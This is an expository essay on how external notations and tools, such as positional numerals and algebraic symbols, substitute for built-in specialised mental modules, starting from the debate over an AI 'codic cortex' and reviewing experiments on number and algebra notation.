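# External notations and tools as human substitutes for built-in specialised representations

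## The claimed advantage of built-in modules and the reply from outside tools

An external representation is information that a thinker keeps outside the head, on paper, on a screen, in objects or in other people, in a form that someone can read and work on. Examples include long division on a page and a street map. A built-in module is a part of a mind or an AI system that specialises in one kind of information and works without consulting anything outside. Human vision is the standard example. The visual part of the brain lets people see that a cup is in front of a book without having to work it out.

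Since about 2000, some writers on machine intelligence have argued that designers could give an AI modules for subjects that human brains never evolved to handle, such as computer code or the structure of molecules, and that the AI would then think about those subjects in ways people cannot. Others reply that people already have specialised representations for code and molecules but keep them outside their heads. Chemists have structural formulas and modelling software, and programmers have languages, debuggers and colleagues. The two sides disagree about how much of a built-in module's advantage these outside aids already provide.

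### What a module is and why specialising saves work

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys the advantages a mind running on a computer might have over a human one, such as faster hardware and the ability to make copies. Sotala suggests that such a mind could also improve itself by designing new mental modules, which are parts of a mind that specialise in processing a certain kind of information. Psychologists have proposed many such modules in humans, including ones for recognising faces, handling numbers and detecting cheats.

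The argument for specialised modules is that they narrow the search for solutions. A problem stated without restrictions has endlessly many candidate solutions, and a system with no bias towards the right ones is unlikely to find them. Real problems have regularities, and a method that assumes a regularity can skip every candidate that violates it. For example, no known method can quickly find the longest route through every network without visiting any point twice. But if all the connections run one way and never form a loop, a single pass through the points in order finds the answer. Sotala concludes that a mind able to write such methods into itself might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even with no advantage in hardware.

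"Specialised" has a slightly unusual meaning here. Following the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, Sotala defines a module's domain by the form of the information it takes in, whatever the subject. For example, the logical rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" applies to any subject, but it works only on statements in if-then form. A module also need not be inborn or located in one part of the brain. This leaves open whether years of practice can build one, which is a large part of the dispute.

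Built-in knowledge can give a predictor a head start that a general learner soon makes up. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses a coin that lands heads 73% of the time to show that some learners are more general than others. A predictor with that figure built in has the right odds from the first toss. A general predictor called Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating heads and tails as equally likely, and after M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Within a couple of hundred tosses, its predictions are nearly as good as those of the predictor with the built-in figure.

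Now suppose the coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever. After 300 tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 101/302, about one in three, and the probability stays near one in three however long the run. A person spots the pattern early and then predicts nearly every toss correctly. Laplace's rule cannot represent order, and more tosses don't change that. The case for a built-in code module depends on human programmers being limited in the same way, lacking a representation that more experience can't supply. Critics think programmers are more like Laplace's rule with the biased coin, where more tosses improve the estimate.

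Yudkowsky calls the module a codic cortex, a sense for code modelled on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. His *Hard takeoff* (2008) compares a person writing code to someone with no visual cortex painting a picture pixel by pixel. One of vision's main functions is to pick out what stays constant, so that a blue cup looks blue in both yellow and red light. Sotala applies this to code using two programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program is recursive (it calls itself on smaller cases) and the other is iterative (it runs a loop). They look different, but a codic cortex would perceive them as the same code. Yudkowsky's *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) adds that the module would only perceive code and would not write it. It suggests that the module might work by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical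 inputs and a thousand random ones, to build up a picture of what the line does. A later forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, says the difficulty is in separating a program's function from its form and discarding the form. No procedure can tell, for every possible pair of programs, whether they do the same thing, so a codic cortex would have to rely on regularities in the code that people really write. Form also sometimes matters, because the usual recursive program makes about 2.7 million calls to reach the thirtieth Fibonacci number, while the loop takes about thirty steps.

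The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the larger idea *quality superintelligence*, meaning a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter in kind. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes this from minds that do what ours do but much faster, and from large groups of lesser minds that do well together. The gap between people and other animals gives some sense of the difference in kind, since a chimpanzee would not learn algebra just by having more time. Bostrom also raises the possibility of useful mental talents that no human has, such as a sense for code. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* summarises his chapter on the subject for a reading group.

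### The reply from skill and from tools

In a comment on *Hard takeoff*, a reader told Yudkowsky that the painter comparison sounded wrong, because acquired skill matters more than having a dedicated sense. Painting with a brush is not a natural ability, and painters learn their eye for colour and shape. Most people with good hearing could not name the harmonies in their favourite tunes.

The objection has some force, because almost everyone has a visual cortex and hardly anyone paints well, so the module cannot be what makes a good painter. It could still be what makes painting possible at all, which is all Yudkowsky's comparison requires. Yudkowsky had already conceded something similar in 2000, when he wrote that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, has no chess cortex, only an ordinary visual cortex and some extremely powerful concepts formed on top of it. So a person can reach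 the top of a field using brain systems that evolved for something else.

The commenter also gave the example that computers paint very well, citing the video game *Crysis*. Someone replied that they do it with dedicated graphics hardware, and suggested trying it on an ordinary processor. Another reader pointed out that good ordinary processors could by then draw games that were seven or eight years old. The exchange seems to support both sides about equally, since special-purpose hardware gave computers a lead of some years but was also a part that anyone could buy.

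*Singularity and the codic cortex*, published by the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies, makes the case for tools more fully. It opens with a joke about a programmer who produced thousands of working lines a day before learning about loops. The author's first 10,000 lines went onto punched cards. Software later took over the routine work and languages became more abstract, until a few lines could do the work of a box of cards from the 1970s. The author sees no argument why improving a mind this way, by adding ideas and tools at the top, should work less well than rearranging it from below. The author grants that machines are faster at the bookkeeping in programming, but denies that this advantage extends to the hard part, designing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about. The punched-card example supports the claim that an unchanged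 brain can become far more productive in an unnatural subject when its notation, a system of written marks with rules for combining and changing them, improves, but it is not evidence for or against the author's prediction about machines.

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, takes the argument furthest. In the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. A person of high potential born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few intellectual challenges, which would have limited what they achieved. Most of what has changed since then is outside the brain. In a line that MIRI quotes, Chollet writes that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". If so, a better brain improves only one component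 of the system, and the other components still limit what the whole can do. In March 2026 Chollet applied the point to the usual list of machine advantages, arguing that people can mostly get speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall from external cognitive tools too.

These points make a stronger case together than any of them alone. A module is useful because it exploits the regularities of a subject. Notations and software can exploit the same regularities, and people have been building such tools for thousands of years. With practice, people come to do some of the tool's work in their heads, which is the commenter's point about skill. Anyone can also improve a tool without having to understand, or risk damaging, the mind that uses it.

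In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that people think with tools. He argues that an AI would have tools too, and could have a continuous, high-bandwidth connection to them, so human reliance on tools gives no reason to expect AI to progress slowly. As a sign of how narrow human connections are, he cites a game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum under the lead of four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and Kasparov was a better chess player than his opponents. Yudkowsky's other example is harder to dismiss. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, overtook the whole recorded human tradition of the game after three days of playing against itself. In Go, at least, centuries of recorded knowledge did not keep people ahead, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most subjects lack.

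Another, older answer is that a tool is the wrong kind of thing altogether. In 2000 Yudkowsky argued that a spreadsheet is not a "budgetary cortex", because a sense belongs to a larger system in which it helps form concepts, and a spreadsheet does not. This seems too quick. A spreadsheet forms no concepts on its own, but the same post calls a sensory modality by itself "helpless". The fair comparison is with an accountant using a spreadsheet, and accountants do form concepts with its help. A better and harder question is whether the accountant and the spreadsheet are connected closely enough to count as one system.

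### Same information, different work

A cleaner way to put the disagreement comes from Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader could infer from either one everything that is in the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. Larkin and Simon test the idea on a mechanics problem with pulleys, but a handful of points is enough to show it:

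| x | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

A graph of these seven points shows at a glance a smooth hump with its top at x = 3. The table holds the same information, but to find the top, a reader has to go through every y value while remembering the largest so far. To see that the hump is smooth, the reader has to put the points in order and compare the steps between neighbours. This is a minor nuisance with seven points but hopeless by eye with seven thousand. The table is still better for someone who needs the exact value at x = 5 for a calculation.

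Whether a representation is "quick and easy" to use depends on the reader as well as the page. In Larkin and Simon's account, the data are on the paper but the procedures for using them are in the solver's memory, and without those procedures even the best diagram is useless. They mention people who read Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English fluently in Roman letters but struggle with Russian in Roman letters. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, goes further, arguing that the method ranks a representation only together with a particular way of using it.

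A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation that a machine can, so informational equivalence between a module and a well-equipped person is easy to achieve. The dispute is about computational equivalence. A programmer who wonders whether the two Fibonacci programs agree can run both on the first thirty inputs and compare the results within seconds. This gives evidence rather than proof, but it is very nearly the procedure Yudkowsky proposed for the inside of the codic cortex. The programmer, however, has to think of the question, set up the test and read the output, and each such consultation takes time and effort. A codic cortex would make it apparent that the two programs are the same before the programmer thought to check.

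### Three comparisons

Much of the disagreement comes from people setting different pairs side by side.

The blind painter example compares an unaided person with an AI, which is where the machine's advantage looks largest. This comparison is the right one for asking what brains can do, but it is a poor guide to what people can do, because hardly anyone works without tools. One commenter under *Hard takeoff* invited readers to give up their phone, computer and internet connection and see what paid job they could get.

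Chollet compares an AI with a person who has tools, rather than an unaided person, and credits the person with everything that civilisation has made available. If a programmer with a test runner does as well on some task as a codic cortex would, the module adds little for that task. But the comparison is unfair to the AI if it has to work without tools it could use.

When both the person and the AI have tools, access to a compiler or a database no longer favours either. The AI's advantage then depends on smaller differences in how long each consultation takes, how much each party loses in translating the problem into the tool's terms and the answer back, and how well each chooses what to ask. A tool that does nearly all the work should narrow the gap between them, while one whose output takes great skill to interpret could widen it. Yudkowsky's point about high-bandwidth tools applies here,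 but a calculator that an AI calls as a separate program is still an outside tool, however fast the connection. In the Fibonacci case, the person and the AI could run the same test, so the only advantage of a codic cortex would be not having to think of running it.

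## How positional numerals move arithmetic onto the page

Numerals are a good first test of how much an external tool can add to a mind, because some people grow up without them and psychologists have measured what those people can do.

### Number without numerals

People can compare quantities roughly without counting. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Numerical Cognition*, most people who briefly see a picture of 50 apples and then one of 30 can tell that the first had more. Pigeons, mice and fish can make similar judgements. Success depends on the ratio between the two quantities, so 50 against 30 is easy, while judgements of 50 against 48 are close to guesses. People can also see exactly how many things are in front of them, but only up to three or four, according to *Origins of numbers*. These two abilities are the nearest thing humans have to a built-in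 module for number, and neither lets them reliably tell 17 from 18.

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a Cognitive Technology*, showed Pirahã adults spools of thread and asked them to put out the same number of balloons. The adults did this almost perfectly when the spools stayed in view in a row, since they could set one balloon against each spool. When the experimenter hid the spools or dropped them one at a time into a container, the adults made errors typical of estimating, which grew with the number of spools. The Mundurukú, also of the Brazilian Amazon, have number words only up to about five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, found Mundurukú speakers about as good as French speakers at judging which of two clouds of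 dots was larger, but much worse at exact arithmetic such as six minus four.

These groups differ from city dwellers in schooling and much else, so the missing number words might not be the cause. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal Interference Suppresses Exact Numerical Representation*, avoided this problem by giving the Pirahã tasks to American students. The students repeated speech aloud as they heard it, which kept them from counting under their breath. In the "nuts-in-a-can" task, where objects disappear one by one into a can, they got the number right only 47% of the time. A distracting task without words did not have the same effect. *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* cites work of this kind, along with the Amazonian studies and research on Nicaraguan home-signers (deaf people who invented their own gestures because they had no sign language to learn), as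 evidence that exact number depends on a counting sequence.

The students still had all the brain systems they were born with, but they couldn't use a list of words learned in childhood, a cultural invention that every English speaker has memorised. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learned representations matter for number, but it doesn't show what writing adds, since people can count aloud without paper.

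### What the page holds and what memory holds

The simplest written number is a tally, with one mark for each thing. A tally preserves the count, but people can't recognise more than three or four marks at a glance. *Origins of numbers* describes two remedies. One is to arrange the marks, as the Egyptians did when they wrote five as a row of three strokes above a row of two. The other is to pick a standard group size, called the base, and give each group its own mark.

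Positional numerals go a step further. A numeral with digits *a*ₖ … *a*₁*a*₀ in base *x* stands for the number

*a*ₖ*x*ᵏ + … + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀

so 447 in base ten is 4 × 10² + 4 × 10 + 7. The two 4s have the same shape and different values, because Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025), in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*, define a place-value system as one in which the same symbol represents different quantities depending on where it stands. In a sign-value system, such as Roman or Egyptian numerals, a symbol keeps its value wherever it stands and the reader adds the values up.

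In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1993) compare numeration systems at four levels, an analysis they extended in a 1995 paper. The first level is the number of dimensions. A pile of stones has one dimension, quantity, so representing 447 takes 447 stones. Arabic numerals have two, a digit and a power of ten, and need only three symbols. Roman numerals have three, because they group by fives inside the groups of ten. The second level is the physical property that represents each dimension. The third is the base. A larger base gives shorter numerals but bigger tables to memorise. A full addition table has 100 entries in base ten and 3,600 in the Babylonian base 60. The fourth level is the choice of symbols, which mostly affects how easy the numerals are to read and write.

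Zhang and Norman think the second level matters most, because it determines how the work divides between the eye and the memory:

| System | 447 | How the reader gets the quantity | How the reader gets the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | four coils, four arches, seven strokes | counts the marks on the page | remembers what each shape means |
| Arabic | 447 | remembers what each shape means | sees the position on the page |
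| Greek alphabetic | υμζ | remembers what each letter means | remembers what each letter means |

Arabic numerals show quantity less directly than strokes do. Seven strokes are visibly more than four, whereas a child has to learn by heart that 7 stands for more than 4. But Arabic numerals show the power of ten by a digit's position, which is very useful for multiplication. Zhang and Norman split the multiplication of one part of a number by one part of another, such as 4 tens by 7 ones, into five small operations. When position gives the power, a person can do three of the five by looking. They still have to recall the quantity each digit stands for, and they usually multiply the two quantities in their head too, since most people memorise the table. With Greek numerals, they have to do all five operations in their head.

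### The same sums in Arabic and Roman numerals

Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices*, compare the work step by step. They use additive Roman numerals, in which four is IIII and nine is VIIII. (The subtractive forms IV and IX became standard later.)

To add 3920 and 112 in Arabic numerals, a person writes one number under the other and adds each column, starting from the right. The first two columns give 0 + 2 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. The third gives 9 + 1 = 10, so the person writes 0 and carries 1. The last gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 4032. Each step involves at most two digits and a carry, and the person can forget everything else because it is on the page.

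In Roman numerals the sum is MMMDCCCCXX + CXII. The person puts all the symbols together in order of size, which gives MMMDCCCCCXXXII, and then simplifies. Five Cs make a second D, and the two Ds make an M. The answer is MMMMXXXII, which is 4032 again. Most of the skill is in keeping track of the symbols while collecting, counting and swapping them. The person doesn't need to know that 9 and 1 make 10.

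Multiplication is harder in both systems. To calculate 56 × 72 in Arabic numerals, a person first multiplies 56 by 2. Twice 6 is 12, so the person writes 2 and carries 1. Twice 5 is 10, and adding the carried 1 makes 11, so the result is 112. The person then multiplies 56 by 7 in the same way to get 392, and writes it one place to the left because the 7 stands for seventy. The last step is to add 3920 and 112, which is the sum above. Shifting 392 to the left multiplies it by ten, and this takes no thought once it is a habit.

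The Roman version is LVI × LXXII. Every symbol in one number has to meet every symbol in the other:

| × | L | X | X | I | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | MMD | D | D | L | L |
| **V** | CCL | L | L | V | V |
| **I** | L | X | X | I | I |

The fifteen products add up to MMDDDCCLLLLLLXXVVII. Two Vs make an X. The six Ls make three Cs, and these combine with the other two Cs to make a D. There are now four Ds, which make two Ms. The result is MMMMXXXII. The Arabic method needed only four products, but the Roman products come from a much smaller table. Numbers below 100 use only the symbols I, V, X and L, so the table has 16 entries, compared with 100 for the Arabic digits.

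Schlimm and Neth built simulated agents that followed fixed procedures in Roman and Arabic notation, and counted their steps over 1,000,000 additions and 10,000 multiplications. The Roman inputs were about 2.6 times as long as the Arabic ones. This is close to the expected ratio, since an additive Roman numeral uses zero to five letters for each Arabic digit, or 2.5 on average. The Roman agent read symbols about 30 times as often in addition and about 4 times as often in multiplication. But it needed only 7 simplification rules for addition, while the Arabic agent needed 100 addition facts.

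Most of the thirtyfold difference in reads doesn't come from the length of the numerals. If the inputs are 2.6 times as long and the reads 30 times as many, the Roman agent must read each symbol eleven or twelve times as often as the Arabic agent reads each digit. The addition problems were also laid out in columns, which favoured the Arabic agent because columns suit a notation in which position gives the power, while Roman symbols of the same value don't line up unless somebody arranges them. A different layout would probably shrink the gap.

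The figures are also counts from a model, and a "read" has no fixed length in human time. The model counts III as three reads, though a person can take it in at a glance. Someone learns the 100 addition facts once, over some years of childhood, and benefits in every later sum, while the extra reading that Roman numerals need is repeated each time. This seems like a good argument for Arabic numerals for a person who calculates a great deal, but a much weaker one for someone who adds up a few debts a month.

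The comparison is also flawed because Romans did not usually calculate this way. *Ancient Roman teaching methods help modern school children learn maths* (2017) explains that people in ancient Rome did not write their sums down, so children at a University of Reading event on Roman methods used an abacus or a counting board with dried beans. The Roman counting board is itself a positional system by Zhang and Norman's classification, with columns for the powers of ten. So the Romans already had place value for calculating, and they used their numerals to record the result. A historian interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How Writing Changes Mathematical Thought* (2026) mentions other tools, including the knotted cords, or quipus, that the Incas used for complex numerical records, and a Roman system of finger-counting that Europeans kept using through the Middle Ages. The historian also says that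 multiplying large numbers was difficult "until you had a system that made it easy".

Arabic numerals let people calculate and record with the same set of written marks, which was new. Each move on a counting board wipes out the position before it, so a mistake leaves no trace. When someone multiplies 56 by 72 on paper, the partial products 112 and 3920 stay visible, and anyone can check them later. Usefulness was not the only reason the new numerals replaced Roman ones. In an interview with the anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis for CaMP Anthropology, Grace East summarised his view that Roman numerals declined because of particular economic, social and communicative changes, including printing and wider literacy.

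### Experiments on people

Historical numerals are hard to test fairly because nearly everyone has used Arabic numerals since early childhood. Two groups of psychologists avoided this problem by inventing new numerals, and in both cases people did better with the sign-value version.

Krajcsi and Szabó (2012), in *The role of number notation*, taught Hungarian students two artificial base-4 notations, one sign-value and one positional, and explained the rules of both. In the first experiment, students chose the larger of two numbers. The 24 students included in the analysis were faster and made fewer errors with the sign-value notation. In the second, 19 students judged whether a proposed answer to an addition was right. They were faster with the sign-value notation and made about as many errors with either. The sign-value notation had these advantages even though its numerals were longer,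 averaging 4.57 symbols against 2.71 for the positional numerals.

Some details of these experiments are less favourable to sign-value notation. Krajcsi and Szabó excluded six students from the comparison task for using wrong methods, and five of them had counted the symbols in sign-value numerals instead of adding their values, which would make III larger than XX. In the addition task, students' speed improved more with practice in the place-value notation. They solved only 120 problems in each notation, so it is hard to tell whether place value would have caught up, and an hour or so of practice is a poor guide to what people can do after ten years of school.

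Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, asked whether people could work out a notation without any explanation. They showed 204 adults the first twelve numbers of a new base-3 system in order, for half a second each, sixty times over. Half saw a sign-value system and half a place-value system. If the letters A, B and C stand in for the invented symbols, seven in the sign-value system is BBA, with B worth three and A worth one. In the place-value system it is BA, meaning two threes and a one. (The system had no zero, and C stood for three.)

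The participants then chose the larger of two numbers, including numbers from 13 to 24 that they had never seen.

| Group | Accuracy on seen numbers | Accuracy on new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-value | 89% | 85% |
| Place-value | 81% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. To check that people had learned a system rather than a list, Weiers and colleagues trained another 102 adults on symbols in a random order. This group got only about 53% right on both kinds of number. So people can learn both systems by mere exposure, and sign-value is somewhat easier. But the sign-value group was about a tenth of a second slower on the numbers they had seen, and the two groups did not differ reliably when they put the twelve training numbers in order.

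Children's difficulties with Arabic numerals fit these results. Göbel and colleagues point out that English speakers say "four hundred three" with no zero, although the zero in 403 is essential. Korean number words name the tens regularly. When researchers asked for 32 objects from a supply that included sets of ten, Korean children gave three sets of ten and two single objects at a younger age than English-speaking children, who mostly counted out single objects. Habits that work for whole numbers can also mislead children later. Many think that 1/56 is larger than 1/6 because 56 is larger than 6.

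These findings are compatible with the simulation, though they seem to contradict it. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, distinguish several levels of skill with numbers, from recognising small groups, through counting and calculating, to proving theorems. Weiers and colleagues tested comparison and ordering, and Krajcsi and Szabó added short sums in which participants only had to check an answer. Participants in these studies did not multiply or work through long calculations on paper, the tasks where Zhang and Norman's analysis gives Arabic numerals their largest advantage. A notation that is harder to learn can still save far more effort than it takes to learn. But nobody seems to have shown this directly, by training one group for years on sign-value numerals and another on place-value numerals and then giving both groups hard problems.

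### Length as a clue to size

Another possible advantage of place value is that a longer numeral always means a larger number. A study of 13 historical notations, whose abstract bikenaga posted on a discussion forum, found that the length of a numeral tracks the size of the number best in place-value systems. It measured this with *inversion*, which is how often the next number up takes fewer signs, and *jitter*, which is the average change in length between one number and the next.

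Roman numerals show why the two measures can give different results. From 1 to 10, additive numerals get shorter twice, from IIII to V and from VIIII to X. Subtractive numerals get shorter four times, because IV is shorter than III and IX is shorter than VIII, but their length changes by less on average, 1.1 signs per step against 1.6. The study finds the same trade-off between the older additive form and the more concise subtractive form that eventually replaced it. Because the study measures numerals and not people, it can't show by itself that anyone benefits from length.

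There is some evidence that readers use length to compare place-value numerals. *Early neurophysiological signatures of multi-digit number length* (2026) reports that brain activity differs between longer and shorter Arabic numerals within about 120 to 150 milliseconds, regardless of their overall visual size. In Weiers and colleagues' experiment, the place-value group got 83% right when one numeral was longer and 77% when both were the same length. Krajcsi and Szabó found that sign-value numerals lost their speed advantage when the two numbers differed in their highest power, which makes one numeral visibly longer in place-value notation. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two notations are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent, because only in place-value notation is the longer numeral always the larger number.

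### Taking the notation into the head

With practice, a notation starts to shape arithmetic that people do without paper. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne (2025) had 21 students add lists of four to six single digits, shown one at a time, while keeping the running total in their heads. They call an addition that lands exactly on a round number, such as 15 + 5, a complement. Students got 23% of lists wrong when there was no complement and 17% when there was one. When they could see two digits at once, they chose the order of addition to reach round numbers. With a total of 15 and the digits 6 and 5 on the screen, for instance, it helps to add the 5 first.

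Whether a number is round depends on the notation. Twenty, for example, is written 18 in base 12. So the students were doing mental arithmetic on something like the written numerals, using a regularity that exists only because of base ten. Carrying is also a product of the notation. Neth and Payne quote Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, calling the method of carrying the tens the most important part of the machine. *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) found that notation also affects language models, whose accuracy drops substantially when numbers appear in uncommon scripts or formats.

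The mental abacus is the clearest case of people learning to do in their heads what they first did with a tool. On a Japanese abacus, each column stands for a power of ten and has four beads worth one and a single bead worth five. Seven is represented by the five-bead and two of the one-beads. After long training on a real abacus, people can calculate by imagining the beads moving, often flicking their fingers as they do so. Skilled users can add a series of multi-digit numbers this way in seconds.

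Stigler (1984), in *Mental Abacus*, studied Chinese children who had learned to calculate with an imagined abacus. Neth and Payne report that experts' calculation times depended on how many steps the same sum would need on a real abacus, and that their mistakes looked like misplaced beads. For example, losing the five-bead turns a 7 into a 2, an odd mistake for someone recalling addition facts. This pattern is hard to explain unless the users are running something like an abacus in their heads.

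Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus*, tested children in India who had trained in mental abacus. Speaking or listening to words during a sum disrupted these children much less than it did untrained people. By contrast, the American students in the task with the nuts lost exact number as soon as they lost the use of words. The trained children had acquired a second, visual way to represent exact numbers. Since a module need not be inborn, the mental abacus is a fairly good candidate for one that people have built by practice.

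Frank and Barner concluded that users of a mental abacus hold it in visual memory as a set of separate columns, and can hold only about three or four columns at once, roughly the number of objects anyone can take in at a glance. A wooden abacus can have twenty columns, and a sheet of paper has room for many more digits. Imagining the abacus saves the time of reaching for one, but each bead still takes time to move, and the user has no working to check.

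## How algebraic notation turns rules into visible patterns

Positional numerals help people calculate with particular numbers, while algebra deals with rules that hold for every number. For centuries people stated those rules in ordinary sentences, and comparing these sentences with modern symbols shows what the symbols add.

### One problem in words and in symbols

According to Caglayan's *Algebra Tiles Explorations of al-Khwārizmī’s Equation Types*, Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwārizmī (c. 780–850) was the first mathematician to write an algebra book. Al-Khwārizmī calls the unknown number a root, and the root multiplied by itself a square. One of his problems reads "one square, and ten roots of the same, amount to thirty-nine dirhems" (a dirhem is a coin).

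To solve it, al-Khwārizmī halves the number of roots to get five and multiplies five by itself to get twenty-five. He adds this to thirty-nine, which makes sixty-four, and takes the root of that, which is eight. Then he subtracts the five, which leaves three as the root, so the square is nine.

In modern notation the problem is x² + 10x = 39. The middle column below lists the numbers that someone following the spoken recipe must remember after each step.

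| Step in words | Numbers to remember | The same step in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the ten | 5 and 39 | x² + 2(5x) = 39 |
| Multiply five by itself | 25, 5 and 39 | x² + 10x + 25 = 39 + 25 |
| Add thirty-nine | 64 and 5 | (x + 5)² = 64 |
| Take the root | 8 and 5 | x + 5 = 8 |
| Subtract the five | 3 | x = 3 |

The solver never has to hold more than three numbers in memory, and could write them down. Remembering what they are for is harder. Someone who returns to a note reading "64, 5" after a break can't continue without knowing the recipe, but could finish the problem from (x + 5)² = 64 alone, because the exponent shows that the next step is to take a square root, and the 5 is still beside the x, to be subtracted afterwards.

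The verbal method also needs more recipes. For "a square and twenty-one equal ten roots", the solver subtracts 21 from 25 instead of adding, takes the root of 4, and then either subtracts 2 from 5 or adds it, so that the root is 3 or 7. "Three roots and four equal a square" needs a different recipe again. Al-Khwārizmī has six types of equation in all, and five of them contain squares. A student today can write those five (after dividing by the number of squares) as x² + bx + c = 0 and use one line:

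(x + b/2)² = (b/2)² − c

For the problem with twenty-one, b is −10 and c is 21, so the right-hand side is 25 − 21 = 4. Part of this saving comes from allowing negative numbers and not from the notation, since al-Khwārizmī needed separate types partly to keep every quantity positive. But the notation makes it much easier to notice that the five types are one, because they all have the same shape on the page.

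### What the eye does

In 1911, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead described how algebraic notation reduces mental effort, in a passage that the website book excerptise reproduces. His example is the rule x + y = y + x. In words, the rule takes a whole sentence, and the reader has to keep track of which number is added to which. With symbols, Whitehead wrote, "we can make transitions in reasoning almost mechanically by the eye", which leaves the higher faculties of the brain free for other things. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and are worth making only at decisive moments.

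Grouping seems to be a large part of what the eye does when someone reads algebra. People automatically see things that are close together as belonging together. By convention, multiplication comes before addition, so 5 + 2 × 6 is 17 and not 42, and the usual layout reflects this. In xy + z, the x and the y touch, and the plus sign keeps the z apart. People writing by hand tend to leave less space around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign, and more space still around an equals sign. Many typesetting programs do something similar. A reader's visual system has therefore already split xy + z into xy and z before they consider which operation to do first.

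People who use algebraic notation still rely on a built-in module, vision, which they have found a way to apply to a subject it did not evolve for.

### What happens when the spacing is wrong

In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (2007), Landy and Goldstone tested how much people depend on visual grouping by setting it against the rule that multiplication comes before addition. They showed 51 undergraduates 240 equations, mixed in with 60 unrelated ones, and asked whether the two sides had to be equal whatever the letters stood for. The two sides could differ only in the order of their four letters. A third of the equations had the letters around each multiplication sign close together, as in a + b×c + d, another third had the letters around each plus sign close together, as in a+b × c+d, and the rest were evenly spaced.

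Only some of the equations depended on the order of operations. For example, a reader who multiplies first will find a + b × c + d = a + c × b + d true, but a reader who adds first will think it false, because (a + b)(c + d) is not generally equal to (a + c)(b + d). By contrast, a + b × c + d = d + c × b + a is true either way. If odd spacing only distracted readers, it should have done as much harm in both kinds of equation.

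Landy and Goldstone excluded seven students who scored below 60% on the evenly spaced equations, and analysed the other 44. Where the order of operations made no difference, these students were 2 percentage points more accurate with helpful spacing than with misleading spacing. Where it did make a difference, the gap was 38.7 points. Their accuracy on those equations was 93.7% with helpful spacing, so it must have been about 55% with misleading spacing, when guessing would give 50%. Only one of the 44 did better with misleading spacing.

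The instructions had reminded the students of the rule, and a tick or a cross appeared after every answer. By the end of the 240 equations, the gap had shrunk but was still 14 points. Some students realised that the spacing was affecting them but couldn't ignore it.

The students may have taken the wide gaps for missing brackets. Landy and Goldstone tested this in a later experiment by spacing the equations evenly and including letters that are neighbours in the alphabet, such as p and q in a + p × q + z. Of 65 students, 36 were more accurate when the neighbours stood around a multiplication sign and 14 when they stood around a plus sign, while 15 did equally well with both. The effect was much smaller than the effect of spacing, but students are unlikely to have mistaken alphabetical order for brackets.

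The main experiment used extreme spacing, with gaps of 12.7 millimetres against 1.6, so the 38.7 points are good evidence that people use grouping but a poor guide to how much it helps them in an ordinary textbook. Sroka, Obidziński and colleagues (2026) used milder spacing in *Spatial biases in arithmetic*, a preregistered experiment that adapted a task from Landy and Goldstone (2010), *Proximity and precedence in arithmetic*. They gave 201 adults 200 problems such as 3 × 4 + 8, each with four possible answers. One of the wrong answers, here 36, came from adding first. When the spacing favoured adding first, people were slower and less accurate, and they chose that answer more often.

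*Spatial Biases in Arithmetic* (Obidziński, Sroka and colleagues, 2025), a poster on the same experiment, reports that the wide gaps were 2.5 times the size of the narrow ones. In 2007 they were about eight times the size. Twenty-five of the 201 people scored below 25% in at least one condition. When they were excluded, spacing had no significant effect on accuracy, although it still affected speed and the type of error. Excluding them is debatable, because being badly misled by the spacing would itself produce a low score. The most likely interpretation is that most adults notice a moderate conflict between spacing and rule and slow down slightly, while a minority follow the spacing nearly every time.

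### Signs that look like what they mean

A symbol's shape, like spacing, can match a rule. In 1883 the logician Christine Ladd praised an asymmetric sign for "implies" because "A implies B" and "B implies A" mean different things. By the same reasoning, an operation such as addition, where swapping the two numbers makes no difference, should have a symmetric sign.

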